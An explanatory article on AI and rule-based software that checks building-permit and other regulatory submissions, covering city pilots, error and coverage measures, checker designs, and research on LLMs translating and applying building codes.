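# Automated compliance checking of regulatory submissions by AI: accuracy, rule coverage and reviewers' reliance on the results

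## What is automated compliance checking, and where do governments use it?

Automated compliance checking uses software to compare a submission, the documents an applicant files for a government approval, with the written rules for that approval. A submission for a building might contain plans, forms and calculations, while one for a reactor contains safety analyses and one for a drug contains trial data. The software, or checker, reports a result for each rule it tests. An official, the reviewer, examines the submission and decides on it or recommends a decision.

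Automated checkers run two kinds of checks. A completeness check tests whether the required documents and entries are present, such as a site plan and a signed form. A compliance check tests whether the content satisfies a substantive rule, such as the zoning code's minimum distance between a house and the property line. Many products run both and list the results together, so an applicant can easily mistake a complete file for a compliant one.

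Most of the public measurements come from house permits. Nuclear and drug regulators have also begun to try AI on submissions in which applicants argue a technical case rather than just state dimensions.

### One house permit, from filing to approval

Suppose a builder wants to put a two-unit house on an empty lot in Austin, Texas, and pays the city for a faster review. This example follows the steps in the City of Austin's *Expedited Building Plan Review*.

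In Austin, the builder starts with a web form that establishes whether the project qualifies for an optional automated check against zoning rules, which govern what may stand where on a plot. If it does, she uploads her plans and gets a report by email within one business day. She can revise the drawings and run them again. Then she files the application with the report attached, pays an invoice and uploads the full set of documents. City staff do an "intake check" to confirm that everything is there. Next, reviewers for zoning, trees, building and fire go through the application with her and her designers. The city calls this a "completeness check meeting", but the reviewers can approve the project at the end of it, so they are judging its content too. If they have comments, she revises and they look again. If they reject the application at that stage, she has to file a formal update and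 pay more fees. Once she has resolved every comment, the city approves the project and she buys the permit.

A checker can be used at four points on this route. The earliest is the applicant's own pre-check, as in Austin. The applicant sees the result and alone decides how to respond. Staff often see it too, because Austin and Toronto both ask applicants to submit the report with the application. A reviewer may therefore read the software's result before forming her own judgment, which could lead to automation bias, the tendency to give an automated result more weight than its reliability warrants.

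At intake, the staff who receive filings see the result and decide whether the file is ready for the reviewers. Kingston, Ontario, introduced a checker at this stage on August 31, 2026. According to the City of Kingston's *City to launch innovative platform to enhance review processes*, the software looks for missing documents and assesses zoning and building code requirements, so an intake tool may also check compliance.

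The checker can also assist the reviewer, who sees its report and makes the decision. Slides from LA County on rebuilding show the kind of report a planner receives. The software compares the proposed house's height and footprint with those of the previous building plus 10%, and it measures ceiling heights, room dimensions and window area. The county's planning department lists "need for human review" next to the time savings.

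The fourth place is automatic approval, where the software's result is the decision. No city described here approves whole houses this way, but many local governments approve rooftop solar panels with SolarAPP+, a free program whose development the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) led. According to NREL's *SolarAPP+ Pilot Analysis*, the program compares the installer's entries with building, electrical and fire codes, approves a compliant system instantly and prints a checklist for the later inspection. The installer sees the result, and nobody at the permit office needs to study the individual plan, because officials agreed to accept the program's approvals when they adopted it. The Department of Energy counted more than 125 jurisdictions signed up by September 2021.

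### How to count errors and gaps

A checker can make two kinds of error. A false pass reports that a rule is met when it is not, and a false fail reports a violation where there is none. The names for these errors are inconsistent across published tests. A false pass is called a "false positive" where "positive" means compliance, and a "false negative" where it means a violation was found.

The miss rate is the share of real violations of the tested rules that the checker passes as compliant. Rule coverage is the share of applicable rules that the checker tests. Another measure of coverage is the share of all violations in the submissions that fall under a rule the checker tests.

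The numbers in this table are invented. A city receives 50 house applications, and 40 rules apply to each, so a full review takes 2,000 checks. The automated checker tests 20 of the 40 rules.

| | Checker reports "met" | Checker reports "violated" | Not tested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule really met | 940 | 20 (false fails) | 940 | 1,900 |
| Rule really violated | 30 (false passes) | 10 | 60 | 100 |
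| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The checker gave 1,000 verdicts and got 950 right (940 plus 10), so its accuracy is 95%. Yet the rules it tested contained 40 real violations, and it passed 30 of them: a miss rate of 75%. Violations are rare in this example, at 4% of the checks, so the many easy cases in which the house complies swamp the few that matter. With *v* for the share of checks in which the rule is violated, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the share of compliant cases that the checker wrongly fails:

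accuracy = 1 − (*v* × *m*) − ((1 − *v*) × *f*)

Here *v* is 0.04, so missing three quarters of violations lowers accuracy by only three percentage points (0.04 × 0.75). The 20 false fails account for the other two points lost. A program that marked every rule "met" without reading the applications would score 96%, higher than the checker. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader also knows how common violations were in the test and how many the checker caught.

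The checker's result is worse when the untested half of the rulebook is counted. Rule coverage is 50% measured by rules and 40% measured by violations, because 60 of the 100 violations in the 50 applications fall under rules the checker did not test. It found 10 of the 100 violations, and even perfect accuracy could not have raised that number above 40.

Austin's pre-check tests only for zoning compliance. The City of Austin's *Residential Plan Review* lists the 2024 International Residential Code and the city's own technical codes among the rules that staff apply. A pre-check report with no errors therefore doesn't show whether a home's stairs or wiring comply.

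The effect of a false pass depends on the checker's role in the review process. In a pre-check, a false pass leads to an extra round of corrections, provided that the reviewer later checks the same rule just as carefully. With automatic approval, the non-compliant submission receives a permit, and the inspector is the next person who could notice the error.

### Why agencies want checkers

Permit offices complain mostly about incomplete applications. The City of Seattle (2026) describes two stages, a check for completeness and then a detailed plan review, and says that each usually takes several cycles of submission and correction. In the Stateline news article *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, Sequeira cites a Denver official's estimate that the city accepts only about 37% of applications on the first round. Reviewers have to check every returned file a second time, and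 the applicant waits in between.

Part of the case for automated checking is the volume of applications. Toronto reviews more than 36,000 building permit applications a year, or over 140 per working day, according to BetaKit's *How Toronto is using Clariti's AI to speed up building permit approvals*. Honolulu received around 19,700 in 2023 and carried nearly 5,000 of them into the next year, according to a paper from the State of Hawaii. Limited staff capacity is also part of the case. NREL built SolarAPP+ to relieve what it called "permitting resource constraints" in local governments.

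Dawn Takeuchi Apuna, who directs Honolulu's permitting department, told Sequeira that applicants account for at least half of the back-and-forth and review time. If she is right, much of the delay would remain even with more reviewers, and it makes sense to give applicants the software. She also said she had wanted it to save planners the hours they spend reading and returning incomplete applications, not to replace them. She does not expect it to settle the "grayer areas", where a proposal meets the basic requirements on paper but the site is unusual.

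### Honolulu, Toronto and Austin

Honolulu has gone furthest in making applicants use a pre-check. It uses CivCheck, a product of the Canadian company Clariti. According to the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1* (2026), the department rejects applications for new one- and two-family houses, additions, alterations and accessory dwellings that have not been through the software. Applicants must upload plans that carry a CivCheck watermark. Under the department's *Getting Started With CivCheck*, only the first submission has to go through the software, and applicants deal directly with staff in later rounds. The department still conducts its own review and does not guarantee a permit. Because applicants cannot skip the pre-check, a false fail can delay a compliant project until the applicant changes the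 plans or explains the problem in a comment.

Honolulu's Department of Planning and Permitting reports that applications that used CivCheck took an average of 32.5 days, compared with 73 for the others. They also averaged 7.7 corrections rather than 23.5, and 1.4 review cycles rather than 3.4. A footnote to the department's *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck* says the comparison covers 19 permits with the tool and 17 without. The 19 came from applicants who had volunteered, and people who try an optional quality check may well prepare better plans to begin with. Fewer corrections could also mean that reviewers looked less hard. The figures are encouraging about speed, but the sample is very small and they don't measure how often CivCheck's verdicts were right.

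Toronto launched its own version of CivCheck on August 27, 2026, as a voluntary one-year pilot for residential buildings of up to two units and their outbuildings (City of Toronto, 2026). According to the *Toronto Applicant User Guide* (City of Toronto, 2026), a green check means the AI is confident that the project complies, a yellow check means it is not confident, and a red check means the project likely falls short. The AI does not evaluate some requirements, so the applicant ticks a box to confirm that the plans meet them. Applicants can also mark an intake check as not applicable, and city staff then decide whether it applies. Readers of a finished pre-check report therefore need to distinguish the AI's findings from the applicant's own assurances.

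The City of Toronto tells applicants that using its pre-check tool guarantees neither a permit nor a particular review time, and that the tool "may not identify every issue". In its *Building Permit Application Pre-Check Terms of Service*, the city gives no warranty that the output is accurate, complete, reliable or current, and it describes AI output as "inherently probabilistic". Applicants must verify the output against the official source before they act on it, and the city's by-laws prevail where the two disagree. The city excludes liability for errors and caps any remaining liability at $100 for all claims together. Disclaimers this broad are common for free online services and don't show that the tool is bad. But they leave applicants, who use the tool because they are unsure of the rules, to bear the losses from a false pass.

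After a three-month pilot, the City of Austin announced a contract with the company Archistar in October 2024 for a tool that pre-checks residential plans. The tool went live on September 30, 2025, for new buildings of one to three units, and the city still calls it a beta. The city's *Residential Plan Review Pre-Check Tool*, a list of questions and answers, reports that the tool halved staff time on zoning review in preliminary tests and that its reports have been "highly accurate" compared with staff reviews, but it gives no error rate.

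Many more places are following. Clariti told Sequeira that it was working with over 20 cities, some only at the pilot stage. The American Planning Association has identified more than 70 state and local uses of AI in planning, including 13 in zoning and development.

The US federal government is now funding similar efforts. Sequeira reports that a housing law enacted in July 2026 creates an Innovation Fund of $200 million a year for local efforts to speed up permitting. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has a much smaller programme specifically for this software. HUD's *Automated Permitting Systems Demonstration NOFO* (2026), a notice of funding opportunity, offers about $3 million for projects of one to three years, with six awards expected of $300,000 to $1.5 million each. States, cities, counties and tribal governments could apply until July 13, 2026. The money pays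 for licences, computing and staff. HUD lists CivCheck as one example of a suitable product but does not endorse any.

One reason HUD gives for the programme is the "limited publicly available documentation" of how such systems work in practice. Recipients must report processing times, review cycles, resubmissions and staff involvement from before and after installation. Those data should be enough to determine whether permits are processed faster, with far larger samples than Honolulu's. They will not include the number of violations a checker missed unless a recipient chooses to count them.

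### What is AI in these tools, and what is ordinary software

SolarAPP+ needs hardly any AI. The installer types the design into a guided form, and the program checks it using what a SolarAPP+ flyer calls "yes/no questions & ranges". Programmers wrote each rule in advance, and the same entries always give the same result.

House plans are harder to check because they arrive as drawings, and software has to find the numbers before it can compare them with a limit. *Governor Newsom announces launch of new AI tool*, from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), describes the Archistar product in Los Angeles as a combination of "computer vision, machine learning, and automated rulesets". Computer vision picks out the walls, windows and measurements. A ruleset can be ordinary code that compares a measured height with the permitted one.

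Archistar and the City of Austin describe the company's tools differently. Archistar advertises its Los Angeles tool as "powered by generative AI", meaning AI that produces new text or images. Austin calls its Archistar tool "AI-powered" but says the tool uses no generative AI and is not a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can read and write documents and code. Austin describes a "rules-based engine" that joins map data to a digitized zoning code. The two cities may have different versions, or the advertising may be imprecise. To learn how a checker is likely to fail, a city has to ask which steps use a trained model and which use fixed rules.

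In Toronto, the AI suggests what each uploaded file is, finds values on the plans and gives the reasoning for a result. The City of Toronto says the tool works from a defined set of rules and does not "interpret requirements independently", so much of the uncertainty probably arises when the software reads the documents.

In these examples, the systems that use more AI have less authority. SolarAPP+, the only program that approves permits without a reviewer, uses fixed rules and typed answers about a narrow class of equipment. CivCheck reads house plans, which is a much harder task, and neither Toronto nor Honolulu lets it approve anything.

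## How does a checker turn a rule and a submission into a verdict?

A checker's work has three steps. First, a person or a program translates the rule into a form that a machine can apply. The software then extracts the facts that the rule depends on, such as the size of the house, from the submission. Finally, it compares those facts with the rule and reports a result. In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, a paper on Singapore's building rules, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) treat reporting as a separate step and consider translating the rule the main difficulty.

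A limit on lot coverage, the share of a plot that structures occupy, is a good test case because it looks like simple division.

### Translating the rule

The limit used here comes from the City of Seattle's *An Ordinance relating to land use and zoning*, which sets maximum lot coverage at 50% in the city's Neighborhood Residential zones. The calculation excludes some structures from the covered area, including low decks and the first 36 inches of eaves (the roof edges that stick out past the walls). It also excludes some land from the lot area, including wetlands and protected steep slopes. The limit rises to 60% on lots with stacked homes, where one unit sits above another.

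A programmer could write the rule like this:

```
lot_area = area inside the lot lines
           minus stream corridors
           minus wetlands and their buffers
           minus submerged land and shoreline setbacks
           minus protected steep slopes

covered  = total area of structures, leaving out
           underground structures
           the first 36 inches of eaves and similar features
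           decks 36 inches or less above existing grade
           open porches and steps up to 4 feet high

limit    = 60% if the homes are stacked, otherwise 50%

if any value is missing:          report "cannot check"
if covered / lot_area <= limit:   report "met"
otherwise:                        report "violated"
```

"Existing grade" is the ground level before construction. The sketch omits a few special cases, such as a 60% limit for some courtyard housing near frequent transit. The ordinance has no equivalent of the "cannot check" line. A human reviewer who can't find a deck's height asks for it, but a programmer has to anticipate that the height might be missing and write an instruction for that case.

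A checker's accuracy also depends on the source that the programmer works from. The City of Seattle's *Summary of Updated Rules in Neighborhood Residential Zones* (2026) gives the 50% limit and mentions the reduction for wetlands and slopes, but it leaves out the exception for decks. That omission is reasonable in a four-page guide for the public, but a checker built from the guide would wrongly fail some houses.

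A vendor also cannot copy the finished rule from one city to another. The Larkspur Municipal Code, in California, excludes a deck from the calculation only if it is 18 inches high or less. The Municipality of Anchorage's *Lot Coverage* page exempts structures less than 30 inches above the ground level after any earth-moving, whereas Seattle measures from the ground level before it. A deck exactly 30 inches high on level, undisturbed ground would count in Larkspur and Anchorage but not in Seattle.

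### Extracting the facts and comparing them

Suppose an applicant wants to build one house in Seattle on a lot of 50 by 100 feet, with no wetlands or steep slopes. The application is invented, and its plans contain these measurements:

| Item | Measurements | Area (sq ft) | Counts as coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, to the outer walls | 38 × 50 ft | 1,900 | Yes |
| Detached garage | 22 × 20 ft | 440 | Yes |
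| Deck, 30 inches above existing grade | 20 × 15 ft | 300 | No |
| Eaves of the house | 2 ft on every side | 368 | No |

A person reads these numbers off the plans in a minute or two. Software that starts from a PDF has to recognize the text of each dimension, work out which line the dimension belongs to, and decide whether that line is a wall, a roof edge or a property boundary. The deck's outline is on the site plan, but its height is probably on a side view on another sheet, so the software must match the two drawings. Wetlands may not appear on the plans, in which case the checker needs a city map.

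The house and garage cover 2,340 square feet (1,900 + 440), which is 46.8% of the 5,000-square-foot lot. This is below 50%, so the checker reports that the rule is met.

### How one mistake changes the verdict

Each mistake in this table changes the verdict. In the third and fifth rows, the facts also differ slightly from the original example, so that the house actually breaks the rule.

| Step | Mistake | Checker's result | Correct result | Type of error |
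|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The programmer omits the deck exception | 2,640 ÷ 5,000 = 52.8%, violated | 46.8%, met | False fail |
| Translation | The checker still applies the 2025 limit of 35% | 46.8%, violated | 46.8%, met | False fail |
| Extraction | The software reads a 40-inch-high deck as 30 inches | 46.8%, met | 52.8%, violated | False pass |
| Extraction | The software takes the roof outline for the walls | 2,708 ÷ 5,000 = 54.2%, violated | 46.8%, met | False fail |
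| Comparison | The program has no wetland data and assumes zero, but 600 sq ft of the lot is wetland buffer | 46.8%, met | 2,340 ÷ 4,400 = 53.2%, violated | False pass |

Dropping an exception can cause either kind of error. The deck exception relaxes the rule, so omitting it leads to false fails. Omitting the wetland provision leads to false passes because that provision makes the rule stricter.

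A checker using an out-of-date edition can also wrongly fail or wrongly pass a submission. Until January 2026, the City of Seattle's *Chapter 23.44 Neighborhood Residential and Section 23.42.022 ADUs* (2025) limited a single house on a lot of 5,000 square feet or more to 35% coverage, so a checker using the old rule would fail the example house. But the old chapter also let an owner count half the width of an adjoining alley toward the lot area, up to 10%, an allowance missing from the new lot-coverage section. For example, a house and a detached backyard cottage might together cover 2,600 square feet of a 5,000-square-foot lot with a 16-foot alley along its 50-foot rear boundary. Both editions set the limit for this lot at 50%. Under the old rule, the lot counts as 5,400 square feet, so coverage is 48.1% and the buildings pass. Under the new rule, coverage is 52%, which is a violation.

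Some misreadings cancel out. If the software gets the scale of a drawing wrong, its areas for the house and the lot are off by the same factor, so the coverage percentage stays the same. But the error doesn't cancel out if the checker measures the house from the drawing and takes the lot's area from a city map. If it treated a half-size print as full size, it would measure the house as 585 square feet instead of 2,340, and the calculated coverage would fall to 11.7%.

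Missing data is the most avoidable cause of a false pass. Many programs treat an empty field as zero by default, and zero complies with most maximums. The remedy is a third result besides pass and fail, like the "cannot check" line above or the yellow check in Toronto's tool. This is somewhat less convenient for the applicant, because a checker that reports every gap will return many unresolved items.

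Applicants are likely to report false fails, because a false fail blocks their permit. They have no such reason to question a false pass, even if they notice it. A city that judges its checker by complaints will therefore hear mostly about false fails, which are the less dangerous error.

### Four ways to build a checker

The main designs differ in how they divide the work between fixed code and trained models.

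| Design | What a person can inspect | What varies between runs | What can fail silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers write the rules and apply them to a labelled 3D model | The rule code, if the vendor shows it, and the values in the model | Nothing, if the model and rules stay the same | Missing or wrong labels, outdated rules |
| An LLM translates each rule into code | The code, before anyone relies on it | The code, whenever the LLM writes it afresh | Code that runs but tests the wrong thing |
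| An LLM reads the submission and judges it | The LLM's explanation and the passages it cites | Possibly everything, including the verdict | A wrong table, a skipped exception, a misread value |
| AI extracts the facts and fixed logic decides | The extracted values and the rule code, separately | The extracted values | A plausible misreading, or a rule that nobody encoded |

#### Hand-written rules on a building model

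A building information model (BIM) is a 3D model whose parts have labels and properties. A door, for example, is labelled as a door and has a stored width, so the software doesn't need to infer these from lines on a drawing. A programmer writes each rule as ordinary code that looks up the relevant parts and tests their values. The same model always gets the same result, and anyone with access to the code can trace a verdict to a specific line and part of the building. Users may not have that access, though, and Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, describe many existing systems as "black boxes" that users find hard to understand or modify.

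Writing the code is laborious. Shi and colleagues worked with expert-written scripts for Singapore's drainage, sewerage and fire rules. Each script contained 2 to 80 functions, or named blocks of code. Each time the regulations are amended, someone may have to find and change the right functions.

Hand-written rules also depend on the model's labels. If a designer models the deck in the Seattle example as landscaping, a program that adds up the structures will leave it out, however high it is. Singapore's Building and Construction Authority (BCA) asks for models in a version of IFC, an open file format that different design programs can read. BCA's *What is IFC?* warns that information missing from the designer's own model will also be missing from the exported file, and that errors carry over too. According to BCA's *New data requirements and technology*, engineers may show some details,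 such as the couplers that join reinforcing bars, in flat drawings, with a reference in the model. A checker that reads only the model can't test those details.

#### An LLM that writes the rule code

Madireddy and colleagues used LLMs to write the code instead. They gave the LLM the text of one rule, the software versions and, for most rules, a hint about which category of building part to look up. The LLM returned a Python script, which the researchers ran inside Revit, a building design program. If the script stopped with an error, they sent the error message back to the LLM and tried again. They applied 12 rules, some to a model of a house and others to one of an office building.

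The paper's "success rate" is the number of scripts that ran correctly divided by the number of attempts. It measures only whether the code runs, and a script can run without errors while testing the wrong thing. At least three of the paper's examples appear to do this.

One of the rules requires the "required exit" from a house to be 36 inches wide. The script checks every door in the model and reports nine as non-compliant, seven of them 30 inches wide and two less than 16 inches wide. No ordinary house has nine required exits, so most of these are probably interior or closet doors that the script wrongly failed. Another rule requires one room of at least 120 square feet and sets a minimum of 70 square feet for most other rooms. As the paper describes it, the script applies the 120-square-foot minimum to all habitable rooms, so it would fail a lawful bedroom of 100 square feet.

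The script for office ventilation makes the more dangerous error. The rule requires 5 cubic feet of outdoor air per minute for each person, plus 0.06 for each square foot of floor. According to the paper's description, the script tests only the floor-area requirement. An office of 200 square feet with two occupants needs 22 cubic feet per minute (10 + 12), but the script would accept 12.

None of these scripts would produce an error message, so sending error messages back to the LLM could not have exposed the problem. A building official who read the scripts probably would have noticed it. The main attraction of this design is that an expert can read the translated rule, correct it once and then use it on every application. If the LLM writes a new script for each submission, the city loses that benefit, because two applicants may face slightly different versions of the same rule.

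Shi and colleagues give the LLM a smaller part of the job. They trained Mistral 7B, a fairly small open model, on Singapore regulations paired with expert code. The model drafts only a skeleton (the names and arrangement of the functions), and experts write the contents. The researchers chose this division because a complete script would be more likely to contain plausible but incorrect detail. Even the skeletons need careful editing, because after the final stage of training they still averaged 18.6 classes or functions that were absent from the expert version.

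#### An LLM that judges directly

The third design skips the code and gives the LLM the submission and the relevant rules. The LLM then writes a verdict with reasons. To find the rules, developers often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the rulebook for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt.

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Building Code Review*, asked several LLMs how much lighting power the 2022 edition of ASHRAE 90.1, a widely used energy standard, allows in a bank of 500 square metres. The answers included the correct figure, 3,019 watts, and three wrong ones: 5,400, 5,500 and 7,585 watts. The answers varied with the table that the LLM chose, and the larger models often took values from an appendix for rating a building's overall energy performance instead of the table of design limits. A checker using any of the three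 wrong figures would have passed a bank with 5,000 watts of lighting.

This was one question, put to models that newer ones have since surpassed, so it provides little evidence of how often a current LLM would choose the wrong table. It does show why the error is hard to spot, since the LLM can quote a real table from the right edition of the right standard and still apply a limit meant for another purpose.

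The four answers show variation between models. A single model's answers can also vary from run to run because LLMs normally generate text with some randomness. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which Shi and colleagues set to zero when they compared commercial LLMs. A lower temperature makes the output more repeatable but not more correct.

An explanation helps a reviewer only if she checks it against the documents. Madireddy and colleagues also had an LLM write a compliance report on the doors in a model. The report describes three doors as 0.70 metres wide, then recommends replacing the doors that are 0.78 metres wide. It also accepts doors of 0.90 metres, though the rule for the required exit calls for 0.914 metres. The report is fluent, so a reviewer could easily miss these errors.

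Direct judgment still has one clear advantage over fixed code. Wan and colleagues point out that developers can add new documents without rebuilding the system, so an LLM can attempt rules that nobody has programmed.

#### AI for the facts, fixed logic for the decision

Wan and colleagues asked a hybrid system the same question about the bank. An LLM extracted the floor area, building type and edition of the standard, and passed them to COMcheck, a US Department of Energy program in which experts have encoded energy rules. COMcheck calculated the allowance, and the LLM put the result into a sentence. The system consistently gave 3,019 watts.

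The question stated the floor area and building type, so the LLM didn't have to do the difficult work of reading them from plans. If the LLM had classified the bank as an office, COMcheck would have calculated the limit for the wrong building type. The hybrid also can't check anything that COMcheck doesn't cover.

A system that simply converts units can apply the wrong requirement. Wan and colleagues note that the metric edition of the standard uses rounded thresholds, giving 2,300 square metres where the other edition gives 25,000 square feet (about 2,323 square metres). A building of 2,310 square metres is therefore above the threshold in the metric edition and below it in the other.

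For numerical rules such as lot coverage, the hybrid is probably the best of the four designs for cities that receive drawings rather than labelled models, because it limits the uncertainty to a short list of extracted values. A reviewer can check a reading in seconds, without redoing the calculation, if the report includes the value ("deck height: 30 inches") and the sheet where the software found it. Most of this advantage is lost if the report gives only a green check, because she can't see a misreading. The Archistar tool in Los Angeles, which uses computer vision and automated rulesets, appears to be a hybrid.

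### From BP-Expert to language models

Governments were trying to automate plan checking long before LLMs existed. In 1995, Singapore launched CORENET, a programme to move construction paperwork onto computer networks. The National Computer Board's *Technology Blueprint for the Local Construction Industry in Place* (1996) announced that the first plan-checking system, BP-Expert, would follow in early 1997. Architects would submit drawings from their usual design software, by CD-ROM or over a network. Six architectural firms were testing whether the system suited local drafting habits, and software vendors were adapting their products to it. The government hoped that firms would eventually check their own work and submit only the plans that needed a waiver.

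Progress was slower than that announcement implied. AECbytes' *CORENET e-PlanCheck*, a trade publication article, recalls an earlier finding that CORENET was "not quite working yet", then describes it as a reality that had inspired other countries. The software company Graphisoft described a planned successor to BP-Expert that would use the IFC format and so work from labelled building parts.

The United States took up the idea through the International Code Council (ICC), a non-profit organization whose model codes most US communities use. In *ICC, Fiatech Venture Takes Code Compliance into Digital Age* (2013), the council announced an agreement with Fiatech, an industry group, to support a project called AutoCodes. The project was converting two chapters of the International Building Code, on exits and accessibility, into rulesets that software could apply to 3D models. The partners also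 wanted a certification process to confirm that the rulesets matched the code, which would guard against mistranslations like the one in the ventilation script.

Singapore meanwhile worked on improving submissions. By 2015 it required building models for public projects larger than 5,000 square metres, according to *Global advancements in BIM-based building e-permit system adoption* (Sun and Kim, 2026). Its current platform, CORENET X, has revived the idea of self-checking. BCA's *Technological Enablers* describes an automated model checker, still under development, that consultants could use before they submit. It is intended only for "straightforward regulatory requirements". The software company Solibri has announced a trial for CORENET X that encodes a set of accessibility rules, such as door clearances and ramp gradients, so these projects are still starting with geometry almost three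 decades after BP-Expert.

Researchers also tried to automate the translation. Shi and colleagues review programs that used word patterns and dictionaries of building terms to extract requirements from regulations and turn them into logic. They also review early experiments in which ChatGPT wrote Python from building codes, and systems in which LLMs plan and carry out a check in several steps. The 2025 and 2026 systems described above belong to this later work. LLMs have made it much easier to produce a first draft of a rule, but Wan and colleagues still recommend a fixed program for formal enforcement, and Shi and colleagues rely on experts to complete the code.

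## How much of a rulebook can be checked automatically?

An automated checker's coverage depends on whether the city measures it as a percentage of all the clauses in its codes, of the rules that apply to a particular project, or of the violations that applicants commit.

### Three denominators

In this invented example, a city's codes contain 2,000 rules, and 300 of them apply to a two-unit house. In one year, reviewers find 500 violations in applications for such houses. Of these 300 rules, Tool A checks the 60 that applicants break most often. Tool B checks 800 rules that are easy to program, but most of them concern offices, hospitals and towers.

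| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules tested | 60 | 800 |
| Share of the 2,000 rules in the codes | 3% | 40% |
| Share of the 300 rules for a house | 20% (60 rules) | 30% (90 rules) |
| Share of the 500 violations | 70% (350 violations) | 20% (100 violations) |

Tool B covers far more clauses than Tool A, but Tool A could catch three and a half times as many mistakes in house applications. Each vendor could truthfully advertise the figure that favors its tool. A city that plans to encode its whole rulebook needs to know what share of all rules a tool checks, because that shows how much work is left. An applicant needs to know what share of the applicable rules it checks, because that shows how much of the review a report leaves out.

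The share of violations is the best guide to how many corrections a tool could prevent, but it includes only violations that reviewers noticed, and it counts a missing handrail the same as a missing fire exit. It also falls once applicants start using the tool. If they fix all 350 violations that Tool A tests for, Tool A covers none of the remaining 150.

A tool that covers a high share of violations may still save little time. The City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* points out that a pre-check removes a round of review only if it flags every correction the reviewer would have requested. If an application contains five violations, and each independently has a 70% chance of falling under a rule the tool tests, the tool covers all five in only 17% of cases (0.7⁵). At 90% coverage, the figure is 59%.

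All three percentages are rarely available for real tools. In Seattle's trial of CivCheck, the configured checks covered 55 (61%) of the 90 reasons for which staff had rejected applications at intake. But the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* says it is unclear what fraction of the requirements in the later plan review a tool could check.

### Easy and hard rules

Most of the examples in the next table come from two studies that sorted the clauses of building codes. *Clustering-based Approach for Building Code Computability Analysis* (Zhang and El-Gohary) examines the International Building Code, and *A Text Classification-Based Approach for Evaluating and Enhancing the Machine Interpretability* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) examines Chinese codes. The last example comes from Seattle.

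| Type of rule | A real requirement | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single measured limit | Door openings must be at least 80 inches high | The height of each opening |
| Limit with conditions or exceptions | In certain kinds of building with sprinklers throughout, dead-end corridors may be up to 50 feet long | The corridor's length, the building's use and the extent of the sprinklers |
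| Rule that needs geometry or simulation | Safety exits in a cable tunnel must be no more than 120 metres apart | The position of each exit and the route between them |
| Rule that refers to other documents | Fire-resistance ratings must follow the test procedures in ASTM E 119 or UL 263, or another section of the code | The other documents, and usually a test report |
| Performance requirement | Doors and windows must "meet the requirements for use" | A judgment about how people will use the building |
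| Rule that an official may waive | A site with steep slopes normally needs a topographic survey | The official's decision |

Even a rule that sets a single measured limit can leave open how to take the measurement. A door opening might be 80 inches high in the wall but only 79 inches inside the frame, and the programmer has to decide which height counts. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Singapore government agency, gives the example of a parking lot, whose dimensions can be calculated in several plausible ways depending on how the designer modelled it.

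The tunnel rule requires a calculation, because a building model stores the position of each exit but not the distance between them. Zheng and colleagues propose calculating it from the coordinates. But in a curved tunnel, the straight line between two exits is shorter than the walking route, so a checker that used it could pass a tunnel that breaks the rule. A limit on a building's predicted energy use is even harder to check, because it requires a simulation. The checker has to simulate the building or rely on the applicant's simulation, and the result depends on assumptions about weather, equipment and occupants.

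References to other documents can require anything from a table lookup to a laboratory test. Software can easily look up steel properties in a table, but it can't test a wall's fire resistance. At most, it can confirm that the plans name a tested design and that the test report is in the file, which is closer to checking completeness than compliance.

Performance requirements are hard to check automatically because of how they are worded. Soliman-Junior, Tzortzopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Automated compliance checking in healthcare building design*, draw on earlier research to explain that such wording depends on context and can have an open-ended range of meanings. For example, a door that suits a storeroom may be useless on a hospital ward. Two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a door meets the requirement, which leaves no agreed answer to test the software against.

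A clear rule can still give the wrong result if it can be waived. For example, Seattle's staff waived the survey requirement for a steep site where all the work was inside an existing basement. A checker that reports "survey missing" applies the general rule correctly, but it has no authority to grant the exemption.

Many clauses belong to several of these types. The corridor rule contains a measurement and two conditions, and its sprinkler condition refers to another section of the code.

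### What share of a building code can software handle?

Several teams have sorted the clauses of a code and counted the ones that software could process. This table gives the figures from Uhm, Malsane and Soliman-Junior as Zheng and colleagues report them.

| Study | Text | How they sorted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uhm and others, 2015 | Requests for proposals for buildings in South Korea | By hand | 14% of sentences are computer-interpretable |
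| Malsane and others, 2015 | Fire-safety regulations for houses in England and Wales | By hand | 19.7% of clauses are computer-interpretable |
| Zhang and El-Gohary, 2021 | International Building Code and amendments, 6,608 sentences | Software that groups similar sentences | 32.6% have moderately high or better "computability" |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | 26 Chinese building codes, 14,498 clauses | A trained text classifier | Average "interpretability" score of 34.4% |
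| Soliman-Junior and colleagues, 2021 | Healthcare design regulations in the UK | By hand | 47% of clauses can become a logical rule |

The teams counted different things, so their results don't show that British hospital rules are more than twice as easy to automate as British fire rules. The two largest studies show how much this difference in counting matters.

Zheng and colleagues divided clauses into seven categories. They gave one point to each clause whose facts are in a building model or can be calculated from it, and half a point to each clause that refers to another document or needs specialist knowledge. General guidance, definitions and rules about construction or maintenance got no points. The 34.4% is the average number of points per clause, although the paper sometimes describes it as the share of clauses that software can check.

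In the paper's breakdown of China's fire protection code, the classifier put 473 of 1,004 sentences in the easy categories, 276 in the medium ones and 255 in the hard ones. The percentage for the code depends on how the medium sentences are counted. Counting only the easy sentences gives 47%. The weighted score, which counts each medium sentence as half, is 61% ((473 + 138) ÷ 1,004), and counting every easy or medium sentence gives 75%.

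The scores also depend on which documents are tested. In the main comparison, three national fire codes scored 58.64%, the highest of any subject, while a national code on "intelligence", or building automation, scored 10.76%. Across 62 national fire codes, Zheng and colleagues found an average of only 36.4%. A vendor that demonstrates its product on a major fire code is therefore using unusually favourable material.

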